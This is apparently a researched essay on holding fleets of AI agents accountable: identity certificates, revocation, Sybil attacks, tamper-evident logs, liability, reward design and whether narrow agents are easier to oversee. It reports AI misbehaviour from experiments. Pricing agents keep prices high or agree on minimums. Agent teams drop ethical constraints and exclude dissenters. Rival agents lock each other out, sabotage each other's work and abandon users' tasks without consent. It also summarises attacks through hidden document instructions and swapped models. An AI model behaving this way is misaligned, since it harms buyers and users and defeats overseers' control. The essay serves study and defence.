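Agents also have to prove their identity whenever they act. Agent A signs each request and attaches its certificate. Before the request reaches Agent C's model, ordinary code at the data company checks the signature, the issuer and the expiry date. The company can also require a signed report of the model, tools and instructions that Agent A uses, and compare it with the versions the bank has approved. This can expose a swapped model, which would pass the other checks because the keys haven't changed. But the report comes from the computer that runs Agent A, so an intruder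 who controls that computer can falsify it.

Finally, an owner may need to revoke an identity or a permission before it expires. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The delayed Enactor in the AWS outage also checked only at the start, and in both cases a second check just before acting would have helped.

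Between organisations, everyone who might deal with the agent has to learn of the revocation, and without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell them all. Designers therefore make certificates expire quickly. If certificates last an hour, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day can take at most about 42 more after its owner stops renewing them. But a billion agents would then need about 278,000 renewals a second, and Reid and colleagues note that frequent reissuing doesn't suit agents that run for a long time. The program may also keep running on somebody's machine after revocation, which only lets others refuse to deal with the agent.

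### What the simulation tested

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They tried 14 kinds of attack on five language models and added ATI's checks one group at a time. Without ATI, 43% of attacks failed, largely because the models refused to cooperate. With all the checks, 84% failed. For three of the attacks, the researchers ran only some of the tests and inferred the rest from the design. For the other eleven, the share of attacks that failed rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them.

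| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no identity asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Somebody secretly replaces an agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| A compromised partner organisation sends harmful content | 37% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in a document mislead an agent | 51% | 52% |
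| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

ATI worked well where code could settle the question, for example by comparing two keys. It made almost no difference when a properly identified agent did something harmful that its permissions allowed. Agent C could have a valid certificate, run its approved model and still misread the units.

The simulation is weak evidence about large fleets. It had 40 agents in one program, and the attacks involved only two of the organisations. Most of the five models were small and older, and four of them also served on the five-member panel that judged the results. The researchers tested revocation only by cutting off a whole partner organisation, not a single agent.

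The amount of computing needed for the checks looks manageable. They took about 174 millionths of a second per request on a laptop. At that speed, a billion agents each making 1,000 requests a day would keep about 2,000 processors busy. Distributing certificates and revocations among thousands of organisations would probably be much harder, and the simulation did not include it.

### One owner, many names

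Checkable names are much less useful if one person can have a million of them, and a computer can make a new pair of keys in a fraction of a second. Using many identities that one owner controls to deceive others is called a Sybil attack.

Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners, or one for about every 88 agents. This shows that the number of people behind a group of agents can't be reliably estimated from the number of agents. The ratio doesn't measure fraud, because some agents may have had owners the researchers couldn't find, and a person can have good reasons to run many agents.

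An owner can use false identities to fake a reputation. A thousand agents under the owner's control could praise one seller, and a cautious buyer's agent would see what looked like a thousand satisfied customers. False identities can also hide a pattern of harm. An attacker could divide 300 harmful actions among 300 names, so a random audit would find only what looked like isolated mistakes.

If every agent were linked to a verified principal, a reputation system could count a thousand endorsements from one owner as one. But somebody has to verify the principals, and Reid and colleagues point out that checks based on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards are hard to scale. A fraudster can also pay other people to register as principals. At $50 each, a thousand would cost $50,000, which might deter someone selling fake reviews but not someone planning a fraud worth millions.

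Platforms can also look for accounts that behave alike, as online shops do to find fake reviews. This is likely to work less well for AI agents, because agents of the same design behave alike even when their owners are honest.

No widely trusted body issues identities to agents in open environments. A commercial platform can name its own agents but has little reason to name those that people run at home. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a web address, not who that person is. A similar service for agents could issue names cheaply but would do little to stop Sybil attacks or identify an agent's principal.

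### Whether an agent may be anonymous

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading commercial identity systems rule out anonymous agents. These systems register each agent, link it to a verified person or organisation, and let the operator inspect what it does. In some proposals, the businesses an agent deals with, or even the public, can also see who is behind it. This reduces privacy, since a patient's agent that compared clinics could reveal the patient's name to every clinic it contacted.

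He and colleagues describe a Chinese national system that links agents to their owners without showing businesses the link:

1. A person proves their identity, including with a face scan, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives another agency, the State Information Center, a reference number for that person but no name.
2. The person links an agent to their record, and the Center stores the agent's public key with the reference number.
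3. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it proves that it belongs to a verified person without revealing which one. The service keeps the proof.
4. To find the owner, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

Neither agency can identify the owner alone, and a thief who stole one database would have only half the link. However, the two halves are separated only by law, with no technical barrier between them. Both agencies belong to the same state, and an authority with power over both can join the halves. Each agency can log its own step, but anyone who can combine the logs to check for abuse can also identify owners.

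Some of the researchers work for agencies that run the system, but they are frank about its weaknesses. They argue that there must be some way to trace an agent's owner, because monitoring, restrictions and reputation don't give an injured person anyone to sue. An alternative would mathematically divide the secret needed to identify an owner among, say, five bodies, so that at least three would have to cooperate. The researchers accept that this would resist abuse better, but it would be harder to run, and the state would probably appoint the five bodies. The European Union's digital wallet leaves disclosure to the user, who could refuse.

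The choice depends on whether owners have more to fear from companies or from the state. He and colleagues conclude that a system like theirs is defensible only where courts effectively limit the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. Without such limits, the system would mainly protect owners from businesses while giving the state a register of their agents.

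Anonymity also makes Sybil attacks harder to stop. A service in the Chinese system can't tell whether a thousand agents belong to a thousand people or to one, so an owner it bans can return with a new agent. Authorised government agencies can ask the Center to cut off all of a person's agents, but the rules for appeals are unsettled. A less drastic option would be to give each service its own code for each owner, much as the ministry gives the Center a reference number. Each service could then count owners without learning their names, though it could also track everything an owner's agents did on that service.

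The system was due to open in the third quarter of 2026, and registration is voluntary under current law. He and colleagues wrote before the launch, so their paper has no figures on how many people use it or how often authorities trace an owner. They also note that agents that share a connector and a key can't be told apart. An investigator could find their owner but not necessarily the agent that caused the harm.

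### What a tamper-evident log proves

An identifier leads from an agent to its principal, but an investigator also needs reliable evidence of what the agent did. In ATI's log, every entry includes a hash of the one before:

**hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)**

H is a fixed calculation whose result changes completely if anyone changes the input. Suppose entry 500 records that Agent C reported revenue of $4 billion, and an employee covers up the error by changing the entry to the true figure of $4 million. The hash of entry 500 no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the change, the employee would have to recalculate every later entry. They would also need the organisation's key, because each entry carries a signature made with it.

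However, the data company holds the key, so it could rewrite its own log. It could make this much harder by sending the latest hash to an outside body every hour, because any later change to earlier entries would conflict with the outside copy. The copy would also reveal whether any of those entries had been deleted from the end of the log, which Nguyen and Husain found would go unnoticed in theirs.

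An intact chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries. It can't show that the company logged every action or that an entry was true when the company wrote it. If the software never recorded Agent C's work, the chain would still be intact. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the signer to the claim that an action happened, though it doesn't prove the claim. If the bank also keeps Agent C's signed reply, the data company can't plausibly deny having sent it.

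Few agent systems keep tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found them in only two of the approaches it surveyed. Delay is a poor reason to omit them, since checking each action before it ran and adding it to a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### What a log has to contain

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a safety rule blocked the first version of the email or that a person approved a reworded version. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them.

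They also prove that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, no number of entries can show whether anyone followed the rule. Suppose a bank requires a person to approve every payment above $10,000. If its log has no field for approvals, an auditor could read a million payment records without learning whether anyone approved the large ones.

The table combines the fields that Nian and colleagues call for with those that ATI records.

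| Field | What an investigator can learn | In ATI's log? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted | Yes |
| Model | Which other agents may share the fault | Yes |
| Time and tool | What kind of action the agent took, and when | Yes |
| Inputs to the tool | What exactly the agent asked for | Only as a hash |
| Results | What the agent received | No |
| Chain of delegation | Who passed on the task | No |
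| Approvals, refusals and retries | Whether the agent got around a rule | Permitted actions only |

Storing inputs as hashes keeps private data out of the log. An investigator who has the original input can confirm that it matches, but nobody can recover a lost input from its hash. The protection is also weak for data that is easy to guess. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in the past century, so if the input is just a date, a computer can hash them all and find the match almost instantly. Adding a secret random number to each input before hashing it would prevent this.

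Full records make causes easier to find, as Chen and colleagues showed, but they are also much more revealing. A complete log of a medical agent's work is a copy of its patients' records, so the owner has to protect the log at least as carefully as the original data.

Records from different organisations also have to be compatible. Unlike the firms that report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, owners of agents in an open environment don't have to use a standard format. An investigator may be unable to trace an action past the first company that kept no records.

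### How much there would be to store

If a billion agents each produce 1,000 one-kilobyte log entries a day, the total is one petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day. That is 30 petabytes a month, a little more than twice the size of Meta's 30 days of heavily sampled traces. Recording full prompts and results might take a hundred times as much space, or 100 petabytes a day.

The amounts are more manageable when divided among the owners. Each agent would produce one megabyte of short records a day, or 100 megabytes of full records. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping six months of records would cost about four cents a year per agent for short records and about $4.40 for full ones. Full records for a billion agents would cost about $4.4 billion a year. An owner could save most of this by keeping short records of everything and full records only of risky actions, but would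 then have little detail about a failure that began with an action that seemed safe.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. But lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

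Many agents will fall outside them even then. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but a system is high-risk only if it is intended for certain uses, such as deciding who gets into a university, or is part of certain regulated products. An agent that orders office supplies would probably not qualify. The Act also assumes that a system has clear boundaries and that its makers and users have clearly separate roles. Neither assumption fits a group of agents from several companies that comes together for one job.

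The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that one NIST centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for putting them into practice, and that another had started a wider initiative on agent standards in February. At the time, no federal law covered AI identity.

China has moved faster. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on the new framework in June. The following month, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (Yicai, 2026) reported the release of seven national standards covering matters such as agents' identity codes, how agents find one another and how they use tools. The standards are non-binding guidance. The first round of registration issued more than 2,000 identity codes, or about one for every 2,500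 agents active in China, judging by TechNode's figures.

### Making the principal pay

The law could reduce the need for tracing by making principals pay for harm their agents cause, whichever agent made the mistake. Employers already have to pay for many wrongs their employees commit at work. Under such a rule, a client who lost money because of the false financial report could claim the loss from the bank without finding out whether Agent A, C or D was at fault. The bank could look for the cause, or decide that a small loss wasn't worth investigating. It could recover the money from the data company if their contract allowed.

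This would put the cost on a party that can choose the agents, limit their permissions and keep logs. Insurance could make the cost more predictable, and insurers could charge less to owners who use spending limits and keep good records. An insurer would also see claims from many owners, so it might notice a faulty update that no single owner could detect.

However, a victim still has to find the principal. If Agent C's owner is unknown or lives in a country that won't enforce the claim, a right to compensation is worth little. If the registered owner is a straw principal, the victim has a claim against the wrong person, who probably can't pay.

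Some genuine principals can't pay either. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a $1,000 safeguard would prevent it. The safeguard is worth buying because the expected loss is $10,000. But an owner with only $5,000 can't lose more than that, so the owner's expected loss is $50, less than the price of the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Compulsory insurance could solve it if insurers charged careless owners more, but insurers would need records to know which owners were careless.

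Correlated failures are a more serious problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers a million agents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10,000 loss in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, give or take a few dozen, and needs about $10 million to pay them. If all the agents run on one model and fail together once in a thousand years, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion all at once. Insurers would probably limit or exclude such losses, leaving victims without cover in the largest failures.

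A rule that always holds the principal liable may also give the companies that can fix the fault too little reason to do so. A small shop can't inspect the model behind its ordering agent. If the shop can recover its losses from the developer, the developer has a reason to improve the model, but the shop has to show that the model caused the harm. Much of the tracing would still be necessary, but it would be done by businesses with contracts and better access to records instead of by injured customers. The rule would not apply to the bank run, because no agent made a mistake.

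Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, but more general laws will cover some cases. New EU product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make producers of defective software liable for injuries and some property damage without proof of negligence. If a producer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court can presume that the product was defective, which gives producers a reason to keep good logs. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as those of the client who relied on the bank's report.

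## Can goals be set for each agent so that the whole behaves well?

If principals have to pay for the harm their agents cause, they have a reason to set those agents' goals carefully, but they still have to work out what the goals should be.

Setting goals should be easier for narrow agents. The builder of a system that acts in every part of life must decide what it should do when honesty conflicts with kindness, or one person's interests with another's, and people have never agreed about that. A bank that builds Agent C to read company accounts has far less to decide. It can instruct the agent to extract revenue and net income, convert both to dollars, and stop if either figure is more than ten times last year's. The bank can then test the agent on filings for which it already has the right answers. Drexler's services have the same advantage, since each needs a goal only for its own task.

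In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee that AI systems will act as people intend in every situation, but grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. Großmann objects that this success does not carry over from individual agents to the group, since every agent can meet its goal while the group does something nobody wanted.

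### Ten agents and two roads

Suppose ten delivery agents each choose between a highway, which always takes 10 minutes, and a back road, which takes as many minutes as it has users. Each agent's goal is to keep its own journey short. If eight agents are on the back road, a ninth joins them because its journey takes 9 minutes there instead of 10. The tenth needs 10 minutes either way, so nine or ten agents end up on the back road.

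| Agents on the back road | Minutes each spends there | Total minutes for all ten agents | Minutes each back-road user adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 76 | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 19 |

The best split is five agents on each road, for a total of 75 minutes. The total is the sum of the ten journey times the agents are trying to shorten, but they miss the best split because each one ignores the delay it causes the others. With five agents on the back road, each spends 5 minutes on it and delays the other four by a minute each, so each adds 9 minutes to the total. A sixth agent would add 11 minutes.

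The owner can correct this by scoring each agent on the minutes it adds to the group's total travel time. An agent adds 10 minutes on the highway and 2k − 1 minutes on the back road, where k is the number of agents using the back road. Five agents then choose the back road, because a sixth would add 11 minutes there and only 10 on the highway.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, worked out a general version of this charge, now usually called a difference reward:

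**difference reward = G(what happened) − G(what happened, with the agent's effects removed)**

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies a network that carries data, with an agent at each junction deciding where to send it. Routing costs were up to 32% higher when every agent chose the lowest-cost route for its own traffic than when agents received difference rewards, which are based on each agent's effect on a score for the whole system. The comparison favoured the lowest-cost-route agents, because they knew the load at every junction while the others had to work from estimates.

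Selfish routing can also make every journey slower when a new route is added. In one of Wolpert and Tumer's examples, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each journey takes 83 units of time. Someone then builds a quick shortcut between the routes. Each driver again looks for the best route, and every journey now takes 92 units. This is Braess' paradox, and it means an owner could slow down a whole fleet by adding a fast new agent that all the others try to use.

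### What the charge requires

A simpler way to align the goals is to give every agent the whole system's score as its own. No agent can then gain by lowering that score. But in a large fleet, an agent can hardly tell whether its own choice or a million others changed the score, so it learns very slowly. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer compared the shared score with difference rewards, using 60 simulated agents that chose which nights to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor packed. Difference rewards generally worked much better. One version needed attendance figures only for the nights the agent went, while the shared score needed them for all seven nights.

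Somebody still has to choose G. A bank can do this for its own agents, but ten delivery companies would each prefer a G that counted their own parcels. Somebody also has to estimate what would have happened without each agent. On the back road, this only requires counting the users. In the data network, Wolpert and Tumer had to guess which later traffic each decision affected. They called their guess "rather poor", but the method still did well.

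Comparing results with and without an agent makes little sense for some agents. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which a Thinker wrote out reasoning and a Solver used it to answer a maths problem. They rewarded the Thinker for the difference between the Solver's results with and without that reasoning. They couldn't do the same for the Solver, because removing it would leave no answer.

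The gains were small. In the main comparison, all four models did 1 to 2.2 percentage points better on a 500-question test than with a shared reward, but on a set of competition problems one of them fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used extra computing, and finer versions need more. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) values each message by re-running the team from that point with alternative messages, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the computing needed to estimate each message's effect grows with the number of messages and the length of the record.

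If a judge has to estimate each agent's contribution, agents also gain by looking useful. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that such rewards encourage agents to claim false credit, or to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it.

A more basic problem arises when more agents contribute to a harm than it takes to cause it, as in the earlier bank run. The bank would still have failed if any one agent had not withdrawn its money, so a difference reward does not penalize any of them for the failure. It guarantees only that no agent can gain by making the total worse on its own. A bank could raise its withdrawal fee as withdrawals increase, long before it is in danger, but only if it foresaw the run.

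### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competition normally protects buyers from sellers who only want profit. If two shops sell the same product and buyers go to the cheaper one, each shop gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. So "maximise profit" looks like a safe goal for pricing agents, as long as they don't agree on prices.

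In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in simulated markets, with no way to communicate except through the prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, although nobody had told the programs to punish a price cut. Both prices then gradually climbed back.

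There is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, which found that margins rose where two local rivals had both adopted pricing software but not where only one had. Testing one station's software on its own would probably have missed the effect.

Later experiments suggest the result is less universal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there, which is 68 years for a shop that changes its price every hour, and buyers could overpay until prices fell.

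Bichler and colleagues then tested agents that run on language models, and found that prices depended on how they set the agents up. Agents that named a price every round, after reading the full record of their rivals' prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't identify which difference mattered most. But the results show that an auditor who reads only an agent's instructions, or tests only its model, may miss the cause of high prices.

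Economic theory offers some hope for large fleets, because collusion should be harder to sustain with more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds a model in which differences in patience also undermine collusion, since an impatient seller has more to gain from undercutting now. Most experiments have used only two sellers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets with three to eight, and the results are discouraging. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. These agents probably thought much more alike than agents from eight different companies would, which makes it easier to settle on the same price.

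Reading the agents' reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared nine language models and found that a model could describe its reasoning accurately and still keep prices above the competitive level. An agent might honestly report that it is matching a rival to avoid a price war, a reason a sensible shopkeeper might also give. The experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that a market's operator may achieve more by limiting what the agents see, or how often they can change prices, than by rewording their goals.

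### Good agents in bad groups

Pricing agents compete, so some conflict between their goals and the public's is unsurprising. Agents that work together can also behave worse as a group than they do individually. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model and given the same tasks. In ten tasks, a consultancy advised a client on a problem that had got a real company into legal trouble, such as how to raise a bank's lending profits. In two more, a team wrote software.

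Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than single agents did but followed the model's published ethical principles less closely. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents. Single agents refused more often, but most of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

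The main cause seems to have been the division of work. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In a team, an agent told only to prepare financial projections did so without any constraint that nobody had copied into its instructions. Some agents objected by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped including them in messages. One software task was to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views. Single agents usually added rules to filter out false stories, while teams almost never did.

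With Opus 4.5, a better model, the ethics gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and in software for treating sepsis patients, but it remained as large in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when it worked alone. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Großmann points out that this study and similar ones never established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A team may bring out a weakness that each agent already had, which an owner could miss by testing the agents only one at a time.

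Discussion can change agents' judgements even when nobody divides the work among them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models were more likely to endorse directly harming someone for a greater good after talking with other models than when they answered alone.

Anthropic also tested goals that conflict by accident. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, but the agents soon treated one another as saboteurs, locked each other out of accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. The newest model in the test, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs, though its agents sometimes locked the others out first. In several runs its agents held a contest to choose the language, which was much better than sabotage, but the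 losers gave up the task their users had set them without the users' agreement.

In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Each agent repeatedly asked the system to accept its job, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is the same problem as in the back road example, and these agents were so similar that nearly all of them chose the same tactic at once.

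### The cost of reaching agreement

Agents with different aims might instead talk until they agree. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how many messages this could take. There are N agents, some of them human, and M objectives, one for each task. Each agent starts with its own beliefs. They exchange messages until every pair gives nearly the same estimate of how well each objective is being met. Apart from constant factors, the following number of messages is always enough:

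**MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)**

D is the number of possible situations in the most complicated task, ε is the largest difference that still counts as agreement, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the part containing D by 4 and the rest by 128. D can be very large, since a task that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible situations, and one that depends on 60 has about a billion billion.

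Nayebi assumes that agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, send messages without errors and know what kinds of information the others started with. Real agents have none of these advantages, and with limited computing and unclear messages, the resources needed grow exponentially. The formula gives only an upper limit on the number of messages, so another method might need far fewer, but Nayebi also proves a lower limit and concludes that no method can avoid the problem when the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large.

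This is a serious obstacle if billions of agents and people all have to agree with one another about everything, but most fleets don't need such broad agreement. A bank with ten thousand document checkers can write one specification for all of them instead of letting them negotiate. Narrow tasks also keep D small, which favors narrow agents. An earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that if two agents start with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on D. Copies of one model may come close to having the same starting beliefs, although the people they work for won't. These simplifications would help least with strangers' agents in an open environment. Agreement among agents may also be bad for everyone else, as it was when the pricing agents agreed on a minimum price.

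### What the instructions leave out

Employers can't write down everything they want either. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's goal to a contract. Economists have long recognised that contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee every situation, spelling out every case costs too much, and courts can't verify some of what matters.

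Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same job would walk around the vase, even though no contract mentions it. The worker knows what the employer would want and how other people, or a court, would judge someone who broke it. Shared norms and institutions fill the gap in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some way to draw on the same norms, since designers could never write a complete goal.

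In a fleet, every handover between agents creates another incomplete contract. Shen and colleagues' teams of agents lost their ethical constraints when one agent turned a broad task into instructions for the next. An owner can partly fix this problem with little effort by attaching a short list of fixed limits to every instruction, however small the job. The list would cover only the limits somebody thought of, so agents would still need judgement for the rest.

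Language models have an advantage over the robot with the boxes because they have read a great deal about how people expect one another to behave. A model told to buy shoes probably knows that the buyer also cares about size and price. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that agents often fail to act on this knowledge unless someone prompts them. People also have other reasons to behave well. Someone who cheats a business partner may lose their reputation, face a lawsuit or have to deal with the partner again. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

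Institutions could supply some of this pressure. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes publishing rules for markets in which AI agents might collude, to keep the rules outside any one agent's instructions. Agents would need lasting identifiers to have reputations, and someone has to write the rules. One suggestion is to use principles chosen through a fair process, since people will never agree on a single set of values. Großmann replies that this only replaces the question of which values are right with the question of which process is fair. That is true, but societies have agreed more successfully on procedures than on values, and a marketplace can adopt rules that its members accept for different reasons.

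### Charging for harm

Tomašev and colleagues propose building incentives into the markets where agents trade. The simplest is a fee for harming others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% the same as what is already there, which makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. The operator could measure how much each new entry overlaps with existing ones and charge more for greater overlap.

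A small fee could also have prevented the flood of job requests. At a hundredth of a cent per request, an agent that sent 30 requests a second would pay about $259 a day, while one that sent 100 requests in total would pay a cent. The fee works only if principals tell their agents to take the cost into account.

The size of the fee matters. In the road example, a fixed toll worth 4.5 minutes on the back road would produce the ideal split of five and five. A toll worth 8.5 minutes would leave only one agent there, for a total of 91 minutes, the same as when nine agents use it with no toll. The right toll is easy to calculate when harm means minutes of delay. It is much harder to set a toll for misleading advice, and agents may learn to avoid whatever the operator measures. For example, an agent could reword its repetitive text to lower the overlap score without improving the database. Wolpert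 and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, also found that their rewards worked substantially better than perhaps the most natural way of making an agent's reward reflect the harm it causes others.

For riskier jobs, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent's owner post a bond before the agent takes the job. The owner loses the money if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. A bond therefore works even against an owner who couldn't pay compensation later. But it deters deliberate harm only if the expected loss is greater than the gain. With a 10% chance of detection, a $10,000 bond deters harms that would earn less than $1,000.

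Bonds also cost honest owners money. If the overseer wrongly takes the bond in one job in a thousand, a $10,000 bond adds $10 to the average cost of a job, which rules out most small tasks. A million agents with bonds of that size would tie up $10 billion. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, so bonds may suit a few dangerous jobs better than a whole fleet.

Competition makes this more urgent because safety checks take time and money. A careless agent might charge $1.00 a task and cause an average of 30 cents of harm to other people, while a careful one charges $1.10 and causes none. Buyers would choose the careless agent, even though its full cost is $1.30. As careful sellers lost business, they would have to drop their checks or leave the market. A 30-cent fee on the careless agent would make the careful one cheaper. But if the operator underestimated the harm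 and charged only 5 cents, the careless agent would still be cheaper, at $1.05.

Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more. That could work when the buyer suffers from mistakes, as a bank does when its document reader misreads a figure. It is much less likely to work when strangers suffer, because the buyer would be paying more to protect somebody else. For those harms, whoever runs the market would have to require certificates for entry or charge for the harm directly. Tomašev and colleagues admit that nobody can always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance, so some prices would be wrong even in a well-run market.

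Fees, bonds and entry rules also need an operator who can collect the money and turn agents away. In an open environment, a careless agent can trade somewhere with no fees, and its lower price will draw buyers away from the market that charges for harm.

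## Is a fleet of narrow agents easier to oversee than one general system?

Some researchers expect a fleet of narrow agents to be easier to keep safe than one general system. An operator can see the dealings between agents and control them with fees, bonds and entry rules, while the workings of a single large model are much harder to see. Other researchers expect the limits on each agent to weaken over time, or think the danger lies in the interactions between agents rather than in any one agent.

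Ten thousand document checkers are easier to oversee than a system that could run a company, but mainly because they can do less. For a fair comparison, the fleet must be able to do everything the general system can, and people disagree about whether it would still be easier to oversee.

### The case that a fleet is easier

In Drexler's account, people can decide what goes into each service, what it may use and what comes out, even if they don't understand how trained models work inside. A service that has never received a client's address can't reveal it, however strangely it encodes its messages. If developers train a service with access to a good outside tool, such as a program that models chemical reactions, it will tend to use the tool instead of developing the same skill itself. People can then record each call to the tool.

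Overseers could learn a lot from those calls alone. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. A call to a service for making neurotoxins would be a warning, even if nobody could read the system's reasoning. Developers could also test each service separately, outside any agent whose wider goals might give it a reason to deceive testers.

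Drexler also expects competition to help. Services have to deliver results quickly and cheaply, so developers have a reason to cut anything that doesn't serve the task. In his view, components built this way would have no spare time to spend on plans for world domination.

Tomašev and colleagues base their argument on the market the agents work in. They argue that making a single general system safe would require people to align a hidden thought process, while in a network people could regulate open dealings between agents, give each agent a defined role, and slow down anything that looked risky. They write only that a network "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate", and their claim depends on somebody designing the market.

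In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend building AI as multiple narrow agents, each with deliberate limits on what it can see, remember, plan and do. For example, suppose an office assistant can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page may be able to make it send the private data out. If three agents each have one of these powers, the attacker can't get all three by fooling one agent.

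Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system would be less capable for the same amount of computing, but think the safety is worth the lost capability. They want to exchange the risks for problems people have more experience with, such as collusion and false identities, and don't claim to eliminate risk.

### The case that it is harder

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single general agent.

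Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it along the way. It is hard to see how one service could pass that impression to another that writes essays. Different tasks also need many of the same abilities, so it may be more efficient to put them in one system. Systems that learn their own internal structure also often do better than systems whose parts people have specified.

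Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company may then combine its narrow systems into one and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

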